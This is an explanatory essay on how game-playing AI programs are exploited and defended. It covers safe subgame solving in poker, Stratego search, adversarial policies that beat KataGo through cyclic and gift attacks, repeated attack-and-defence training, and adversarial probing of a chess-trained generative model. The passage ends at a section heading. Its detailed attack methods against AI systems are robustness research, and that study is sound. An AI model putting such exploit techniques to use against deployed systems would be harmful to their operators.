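*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game called Coin Toss. The opponent sees how a fair coin has landed, but the agent does not. The opponent can either sell the coin, gaining 0.50 for heads and losing 0.50 for tails, or play on. If the opponent plays on, the agent guesses how the coin landed, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The agent can also forfeit, in which case it always loses 1.

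The agent should guess heads 25% of the time. The opponent then earns 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, whether it plays on or sells. Its average is 0, which is the game value because it can always average 0 by selling. If the two sale prices were swapped, the agent should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same. The agent therefore cannot find the right probabilities by analysing the guessing stage alone.

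Suppose the agent's precomputed strategy, which poker researchers call a blueprint, is flawed. It guesses heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. An opponent can earn 0.50 whichever way the coin lands by selling heads and playing on with tails, so the blueprint's exploitability is 0.50.

The blueprint also includes a strategy for the opponent, which is to play on with 75% of heads and 50% of tails. Naive solving, usually called unsafe subgame solving, assumes the opponent follows this strategy. In that case, 60% of the coins still in play would show heads, and the agent's best reply would be to guess heads every time. But a real opponent can sell every heads for 0.50 and play on with every tails, winning 1 each time. It then averages 0.75, so solving the subgame has made the agent more exploitable.

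### Offering the opponent an alternative payoff

Safe subgame solving makes no assumption about how often the opponent reaches the subgame with heads or tails. The solver adds a decision at the start of the subgame, where the opponent sees its coin and either enters or takes an alternative payoff. That payoff, 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails, is what the opponent would earn in the subgame by playing optimally against the blueprint.

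The agent could limit the opponent to these payoffs by following the blueprint. An equilibrium strategy for the enlarged subgame must do at least as well, so it never lets the opponent earn more than the alternative payoff with either coin. Entering the subgame is therefore no more attractive than it was under the blueprint, whatever the opponent does earlier.

If the agent guesses heads with probability h and never forfeits, the opponent earns 1 − 2h by playing on with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. The limits of 0 and 0.50 allow any h between 50% and 75%. They also allow the blueprint, so this basic method, called resolving, may not improve on it. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) addresses how to choose among such solutions.

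Another method, Maxmargin, maximizes the opponent's smallest loss from entering the subgame, compared with the alternative payoff. Brown and Sandholm's Reach-Maxmargin also accounts for gifts, which here are what the opponent gives up by entering the subgame at all. Against the blueprint, an opponent who plays on with heads earns 0 instead of the 0.50 from selling. The agent can therefore let an opponent with heads earn up to 0.50 in the subgame and concentrate on defending against one with tails.

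| Method | Chance of guessing heads | Opponent's payoff for playing on with heads | Opponent's payoff for playing on with tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Naive solving | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Resolving, without forfeits | 50% to 75% | −0.50 to 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
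| Equilibrium values as alternative payoffs | 25% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

### The theorem and its conditions

Brown and Sandholm proved that Reach-Maxmargin satisfies

E(new) ≤ E(old) − p · m,

where E(old) is the agent's exploitability before it changes its strategy in this subgame. The inequality applies to any information set through which the opponent's best response enters the subgame. The margin m is how much less the opponent earns there than its alternative payoff plus gifts. The factor p is the probability of reaching that information set if the opponent does everything it can to get there. In Coin Toss, the best response enters with tails, where p and m are both 0.5, so exploitability falls from 0.50 to at most 0.25.

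The theorem requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. The subgame must include every position that either player cannot rule out, and the solver must find an equilibrium of the enlarged subgame. The alternative payoffs must come from a best response to the blueprint in the full game, not just in the abstraction.

The agent also must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after the opponent plays on, a public coin toss decides which of two identical guessing rounds follows. If the agent changes its strategy in only one round, it can let an opponent with heads earn 1 there, because that opponent's average over both rounds is still only 0.50, the same as the sale price. If it makes this change in both rounds, playing on with heads earns 1, twice the sale price. An agent that re-solves whichever round it reaches has in effect changed both, so it has to divide the gift between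 them.

Even when all these conditions hold, a safe method ensures only that the new strategy cannot lose more than the blueprint could. If the blueprint can lose 3,000 mbb/g, the new strategy may be able to lose that much too.

### Estimated payoffs

Computing a full best response to the blueprint is intractable in no-limit hold'em, so programs estimate the alternative payoffs. Brown and Sandholm proved a second theorem for this case, which applies to games without hidden actions. Maxmargin's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the least exploitable strategy the agent could reach by changing only its play in the subgames, provided every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent could earn against that strategy. If the estimates are poor, the result may still be worse than the blueprint.

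An abstraction can estimate payoffs well even when its strategies are weak. Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction of a two-round version of no-limit hold'em that was 0.02% of the size of the full game. An opponent could win 112 mbb/g against the abstraction's strategy for one of the players, but the abstraction's estimate of the other player's equilibrium winnings was 35 mbb/g, close to the true figure of 37.

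Treating estimates as strict limits can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the opponent's estimated payoffs with two hands are 1 and 10. A strategy that lowers them to 0.99 and 9.99 meets both limits. One that changes them to 1.01 and 0 breaks the first limit but is probably much better. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat each alternative payoff as a random number centred on its estimate, so a strategy thatslightly exceeds one estimate can still be chosen if it greatly lowers the opponent's payoff elsewhere.

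The next table gives exploitability in mbb/g for the larger of two versions of the two-round game. The blueprints grouped second-round hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets, and the solvers then treated every hand separately.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Naive solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
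| Reach-Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Random payoffs around estimates, with gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Naive solving did better than both safe methods with the two coarser blueprints, but it made the agent almost ten times as exploitable with the finest one. Testing only on the coarser blueprints would not have revealed this problem.

### Unexpected bets and Libratus

A program can also use nested subgame solving to avoid translating bets that are missing from its abstraction. When the opponent makes such a bet, the program builds a subgame that starts from the actual bet, solves it and adds the solution to the blueprint. It repeats this for every later bet that the blueprint lacks.

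Brown and Sandholm tested the idea in a game where the opponent could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot and the agent's abstraction lacked the 0.75 size. With the pseudo-harmonic translation rule, the agent was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. Nested solving with Reach-Maxmargin reduced this to 119 mbb/g, and even naive solving reduced it to 148 mbb/g. The safe methods also used estimated payoffs here, so the first theorem did not cover any of these results.

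Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus had three components. The first was a blueprint for an abstraction of the game, computed with a version of CFR that samples the game and skips unpromising actions. The second used nested solving from the third betting round onwards, without merging any hands, and solved again after every bet by the opponent. The third worked overnight, computing and adding replies to some of the bets that opponents had often made in the early rounds but that the blueprint lacked.

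In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days and won by 147 mbb/g, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. The professionals shared $200,000 according to their results, which gave them an incentive to look for weaknesses. But repairing the strategy overnight can fix only the gaps that opponents have already probed.

### Learned values in DeepStack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues developed at about the same time, computes a new strategy at every decision, uses it for one action and discards it, so it never stores a strategy for the whole game. Abstraction-based programs had instead reduced the roughly 10^160 situations in no-limit hold'em to about 10^14, and one of them, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015. Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it would hold each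 possible hand given its actions so far. The other gives a limit on what the opponent could earn with each hand, which serves as the alternative payoff in the next calculation.

DeepStack updates the lists as the hand progresses:

- After its own action, it adjusts its range by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values for that action from the strategy it has just computed.
- After a new shared card, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the values for that card from its last calculation.
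- After the opponent's action, it changes neither list.

DeepStack therefore has no need to translate an unusual bet. The next calculation simply starts from the actual pot.

Solving the rest of the game at every decision would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth at that point, given the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges.

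The ranges are necessary because a position with hidden information has no single value, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. In Coin Toss, the guessing stage is worth 0 to the agent if half the coins still in play show heads, but if 60% do, guessing heads earns it 0.20. A network whose only input was that the opponent had played on could not distinguish these cases.

If the network's values are always within ε of the truth and the solver runs T iterations of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

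k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More iterations shrink only the second term, so extra computation during play cannot make up for an inaccurate network.

The theorem requires ε to bound the error of every estimate the solver uses, including those for situations unlike the training data. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million randomly generated situations after the fourth shared card and another on 1 million after the third. A low average error on such samples does not bound the largest error. Situations that a network badly misjudges could therefore be a blind spot, even though DeepStack never merges its own hands when it acts.

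DeepStack, the program that played professionals, did not meet the theorem's conditions either. Looking four actions ahead with every bet size leaves up to 10^17 decision points, so DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. This left about 10 million decision points and let it act in under five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold with this shortcut. DeepStack still beat professionals over 44,000 hands, and local best response failed to exploit it.

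### ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack's designers used their knowledge of poker to choose the network's features and training situations. ReBeL, introduced in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), relies more on reinforcement learning. It combines the public information and the probabilities of each player's hidden information into a single state, called a public belief state. This lets it learn values and search ahead much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Student of Games uses the same design for games with and without hidden information.

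In both programs' guarantees, as in DeepStack's, errors in the learned values add to the bound on exploitability.

A learned value network does not guarantee good results in matches. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) rebuilt DeepStack in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* and found that their version lost to Slumbot, even though Slumbot loses heavily to local best response. Their improved program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by a very large margin and did better than DeepStack against local best response.

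### Abstraction returns inside the search

*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, by Martin Schmid, one of DeepStack's developers, presents abstraction as the leading approach before search took over. Programs that solve one fixed abstraction and then look up their moves are mostly obsolete, but Libratus and DeepStack still used abstraction alongside search. Libratus started from an abstract blueprint, while DeepStack considered only a few bets and grouped hands into 1,000 buckets as input to its value network.

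Abstraction became more important again when researchers turned to games with far more hidden information than poker. A sound search has to consider every hidden position that the public information allows, including those the agent can rule out from its private information. If a poker agent with two kings searched only the positions in which it holds them, the simulated opponent would play as if it knew about the kings. Hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, but in some games a single decision can involve more than 10^18 possible states.

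*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, which handles such games with a learned abstraction. Neural networks trained on records of play sort each player's information sets into a limited number of groups for any given public information. They also predict how actions lead from one group to another, which actions are legal, the rewards, and when the game ends. During play, LAMIR searches this small learned game, so it does not need the rules.

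When LAMIR used enough groups in small games, its strategies were less exploitable than those of Regularized Nash Dynamics, a learning method that does not search during play. In large games, LAMIR won up to 80% of its matches against that method, but these results don't measure exploitability. Merging information sets can also cause the same kinds of error as in older abstractions. LAMIR covers only games without chance events, which excludes poker.

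Another approach is to search only some of the hidden positions that the public information allows. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which beat the world's best human players at Fog of War chess, a chess variant in which players see only part of the board. Abstraction is therefore obsolete as a complete method for poker, but it is still one of several ways to make search possible in larger games.

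### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10^33 arrangements, far too many for the search methods used in poker. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players, and described it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

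Ataraxos learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it proceeds as follows:

1. A neural network proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. The program plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, trying every legal move and using its own trained strategy for both sides.
3. A second network estimates who is ahead at the end of each continuation, and the program averages these estimates for each move.
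4. It shifts its trained strategy towards the moves with the highest averages and draws a move at random from the result.

Like naive subgame solving, this search assumes that the opponent has played and will keep playing as the program would. Ataraxos limits the risk by staying close to its trained strategy. If one move's average result is 0.022 higher than another's, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of only about 2.7. Without the tie to the trained strategy, the factor would be about 60,000.

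Sokota and colleagues tested the search without that tie. Ataraxos's Elo rating, which is based on game results, was 2,218 with the normal search, 2,095 with no search, and only 1,733 with the search but without the tie. They explain that the search without the tie was fitted to quirks of the program's own play that other opponents do not share.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the game's most decorated player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The match was therefore a real but short test against an adaptive opponent.

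DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, shows why such conditions matter. It won 42 of 50 counted games online against people who did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, some of them to Niemeijer and most of the other top-ranked players it met.

However, nobody has measured Ataraxos's worst case. Sokota and colleagues report neither its exploitability nor any attack by a program trained to beat it. Niemeijer had little chance of finding a rare weakness in twenty games, whereas the attack on ByteRL began with more than 125,000 recorded matches. Training a program to attack Ataraxos looks feasible, because Ataraxos's code is public and its original training run cost less than $8,000.

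## Adversarial opponents against superhuman Go programs

Go has neither the hidden information nor the human-designed abstractions that cause many of the weaknesses in poker programs. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, both see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it (its liberties), and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A perfect player would not need to randomise. If a strong Go program keeps losing to a weak opponent, the cause must lie in what the program has learned.

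KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, while the main KataGo network of 2022 had about 47 million parameters. The network therefore has to judge nearly every position by its resemblance to others, as an abstraction does, but it learns which positions to treat alike instead of having a designer choose them.

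### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy, an opponent whose only purpose is to beat one particular agent. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack. Their training method resembles KataGo's own, with three differences:

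- The attacker plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves, so it does not learn to imitate KataGo.
- When the attacker's search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it takes the reply from KataGo's network. Ordinary self-play would assume that the opponent plays as the attacker does.
- The attacker starts with random weights and, as in the Go attacks by Timbers and colleagues, trains against weaker versions of its target first. Here these include early versions of KataGo as well as ones that search less.

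The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, which stopped that territory from counting under the scoring rules in use. When KataGo played without search, it passed anyway, and the attacker then passed and won. This attacker won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, they found a much more serious weakness.

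### The cyclic weakness

The second attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

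With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. If the players take each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. More search reduced the attacker's win rate only slowly. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games using only 600 visits. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

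The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. KataGo, the attacker and amateurs therefore form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer as players of games like Go improve, but this one includes a player well above the human level.

People can also use the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. Other people have used cyclic attacks against programs including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The trained attacker did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero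 and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though its search still assumed they would reply as KataGo would, which was often wrong.

Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the figure to 10%.

### What "robust" could mean in Go

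The later estimate comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), in which Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether three defences could remove the weakness. No one can compute exploitability exactly in Go, so they proposed three other definitions of robustness.

A program is human-robust if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. More exactly, at no point in a game could such a person take over and, without hindsight, deliberately and consistently get a much better result. All the tested programs fail this standard, because amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time.

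Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of its games against a program while using no more compute per move than the program does. An experiment can only set an upper limit on it, because a better training method might produce an equally good attacker with less compute. For a win rate of 50%, the program's own training compute is always an upper limit, since an equal player would win half the games.

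Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an attacker as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program overcame a copy of itself whose search was fixed. Every defended program needed more search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome its own copy.

### Training on set positions

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

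Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received about 3.3 times as much of this special training. A fine-tuned cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker learned a new strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can recapture one. The rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

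In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker for 293 GPU-days. It learned to induce a larger ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

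In the summary of results for the first defence, the original attacker's win rate fell to 0%, and fine-tuning the attacker restored it to 92% using 8% of the defence's compute. The summary omits how much search KataGo used when it lost 92% of the time, so the results at 4,096 visits and above are a better guide to how the attack fares against a strong opponent.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

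For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then fine-tuned the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength.

Every version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ninth attacker, which no version had trained against, won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker used 26% as much compute as training the final version, whose total includes the compute for the earlier attackers used in the defence.

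The defence gave some protection at high search. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. The final KataGo is still not safe at high search, because the ninth attacker can beat it there.

All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Blocking a fixed attack therefore takes little compute once someone has found it. A developer who wants to block attacks in advance must also spend compute finding them, and an outsider can still attack the finished program.

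### A different kind of network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board through small overlapping patches, so KataGo may have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails when the group closes into a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on its own games, and it reached the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits.

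A fine-tuned cyclic attacker beat the transformer-based Go program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter a serious attack on a ring of stones. They could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

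Fine-tuning for this attack took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, and the attacker's total compute was more than four times the transformer's. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. It was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a similar-sized convolutional network, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable.

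The table compares the attacks. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker and the earlier attackers it was built from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the Go program.

| Go program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
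| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Best separately trained | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Pelrine copied several of these attacks by hand, some with much more effort than others. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the project's website, the large-ring attack beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The earlier cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits. The gift attack worked by hand only at a single visit, probably because KataGo must search enough to offer the stones but too little to detect the consequences.

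### Alternating training and double oracle

Alternating attack and defence is an approximate form of double oracle, a method for solving two-player zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. Each side keeps a short list of strategies, and each round has three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each side, find a best response to the other side's equilibrium strategy, choosing from every strategy in the full game.
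3. If neither best response earns more than the equilibrium of the small game, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the lists and repeat.

When the method stops, neither side has a better reply in the full game, so the two strategies form an equilibrium of that game. In a finite game with exact best responses, the method always stops, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many to add.

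In rock-paper-scissors, with both sides starting from rock, it takes three rounds.

| Round | Strategies on both lists | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing earns more | 0 |

The agent is as exploitable after the second round as after the first, so a few rounds may bring no improvement in the worst case. Keeping the old strategies is also essential, because if each side responded only to the other's latest strategy, both would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

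The number of rounds can be very large in larger games. Suppose an attack has 1,000 variants, and each round of defence blocks only the variant the attacker just used. After nine rounds, 991 variants still work, and a best-responding attacker still wins every game. The worst case improves only when the defender blocks the last variant. If each defence also blocked 99 similar variants, ten rounds would be enough.

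How well a defence generalises therefore matters more than how many rounds it gets. All nine of Tseng and colleagues' attackers used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can defend against one variant can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo's defences generalised less well. The attacks did fail on boards smaller than 11 by 11, which allow far fewer positions. KataGo's lead developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved.

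The training procedure also differed from double oracle, so double oracle's guarantee does not apply to it. It trained one network mainly on self-play and games against the latest attacker, whereas double oracle solves a small game between all the versions found so far. Later versions of KataGo still beat the earlier attackers, probably because games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data. The second defence therefore did not fail through cycling, in which fixing a new weakness reopens an old one.

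A more basic problem is that a trained attacker is not an exact best response. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once KataGo used 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker beat the same versions of KataGo even at 4,096 visits. Judged by the earlier attackers alone, those versions could have seemed nearly safe. If developers knew that an attacker always came within ε of the best response, they could stop when it gained nothing and know that no opponent could gain more than ε. No such bound exists for attackers trained this way, so developers cannot tell when to stop.

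Ordinary self-play has a similar gap between theory and practice. Idealised forms of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but KataGo's actual training left it highly exploitable, as Wang and colleagues point out. Tseng and colleagues suggest three approaches that they did not test. The first is policy-space response oracles, a version of double oracle that uses trained networks as the best responses. The second is finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them. The third is updating the program while someone is attacking it.

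### KataGo against humans in 2026

KataGo was still the strongest Go program in July 2026, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. That month Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

Shin had a handicap of two extra stones in every game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to the same newspaper's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

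Shin aimed to protect the lead. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that quickly used up space on the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. For the third, Shin planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In both wins, the final margin was smaller than the head start, so KataGo had gained ground during play.

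Shin played excellent Go and needed two extra stones to beat KataGo, whereas Pelrine used an exploit, deliberately setting up a position that KataGo misjudges, and won after giving KataGo nine. Shin's wins are evidence of how large KataGo's advantage over the best human is under these time limits, but neither those wins nor his loss in the first game is evidence about KataGo's worst case.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost 0–3 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke described playing chaotic moves that lead the program along until it collapses, a method people learned from weak programs built to beat strong ones. Ke said that the method works even when the human gives the program nine stones, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he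 had known it in 2017.

The description closely matches the published cyclic attacks, including the nine stones. But it is testimony, without a game record or any details of the program, its version or its search settings. The claim about AlphaGo is a guess about a match that never took place. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month. Their results therefore don't show whether the cyclic attack still works against KataGo in 2026.

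## Whether scaling removes blind spots

KataGo's record raises the question of whether larger models, with more training data and computing power, will eventually have no weaknesses left to exploit. The argument that they will still have some rests on four premises:

1. Training rewards good average results, so mistakes in rare situations cost little.
2. A finite model cannot learn a separate response to every situation in a large game, so it must treat some different situations alike.
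3. An opponent can steer play into situations where treating them alike is a mistake.
4. Extra scale mainly improves behaviour in situations that resemble the training data.

Scaling could make weaknesses rarer in ordinary use, make them harder for an attacker to find, or eliminate them, and these are separate claims. In the earlier example of a forced situation, the agent met the bad situation once in 1,000 training games. If it came up once in a million games instead, the agent's average loss would fall a thousandfold, but an opponent who could force the situation would still win every time. The argument here is only against the claim that scaling will eliminate weaknesses.

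### Objections to the premises

Training does not have to reward averages alone. Ordinary training looks for the model f that minimises

E[loss(f(x), y)],

where x is an input and y the correct output. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, contrast this with adversarial training, which minimises

E[max over t in T of loss(f(t(x)), y)].

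Here T is the set of changes an attacker could make to the input without changing the correct output. This objective measures the loss under the worst change to each input, so a rare mistake that an attacker can trigger produces a high loss. But developers must know T to train this way, and nobody can list every attack in advance. The Go program KataGo still lost to a new variant of the cyclic attack after nine rounds of such training.

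The second premise is too strong, because treating situations alike does no harm if they call for the same action. Cepheus treats hands alike only when their suits are interchangeable, and it is almost unexploitable in limit hold'em. Some games, such as Nim, in which players take counters from heaps of any size, also have a short rule for perfect play. A model's finite size therefore does not prove that it has blind spots. The premise is more plausible for games such as Go and no-limit hold'em, which have too many situations to list in a table and no known short rule for perfect play.

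Search can correct mistakes after an opponent has steered play into an unfamiliar situation. It made poker strategies much less exploitable in small test games. But a search that stops before the end of the game relies on learned estimates, which may be wrong in those same unfamiliar situations. In Go, KataGo lost most of its games to the cyclic attacker even with very deep search.

A last objection is that even if all four premises are true, they may not matter much. If scale makes weaknesses hard enough to find, most attackers may give up. Whether that is enough protection depends on the resources an attack requires and what the attacker stands to gain.

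### How far a neural network resembles an abstraction

A poker program cannot play two hands in the same bucket differently. A neural network receives the full position and converts it, layer by layer, into lists of numbers. If two positions produce nearly the same numbers, the network responds to them in nearly the same way, much as if they shared a bucket.

However, nobody chose these groupings and no list of them exists. The network may also separate two positions in one context and confuse similar ones in another. The bounds on abstraction error therefore cannot be applied, because they require knowing which situations the program has merged. But the network usually has the information it needs, so further training can teach it to use a distinction it had ignored. KataGo's network received a list of forbidden moves and was still vulnerable to the gift attack, so its problem was how it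 used the information.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether networks learn the rules of chess from lists of moves alone. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each. An attacker then played White against each model, making only legal moves, and won if the model replied with an illegal one. The strongest attacker checked every possible move and chose the one after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The table shows how often models trained on randomly generated games made an illegal move.

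| Training games | Against random legal moves | Against the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 97.2% |

Twenty times as much data reduced failures by 28 percentage points against random play but by only 2.4 against the attacker. The fourth premise predicts this difference, although the experiment varied the amount of data and not the size of the model.

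Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the pieces' positions from each model's internal numbers. If the models relied on this internal board, moves that made the probe less accurate should have caused more illegal replies. Against the model trained on 10 million games, an attacker that chose such moves succeeded in 54.1% of games, less often than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board recovered by the probe has little causal effect on most of the models' moves. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a network acts on a distinction just because they can decode it from the network.

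### What theory says about size

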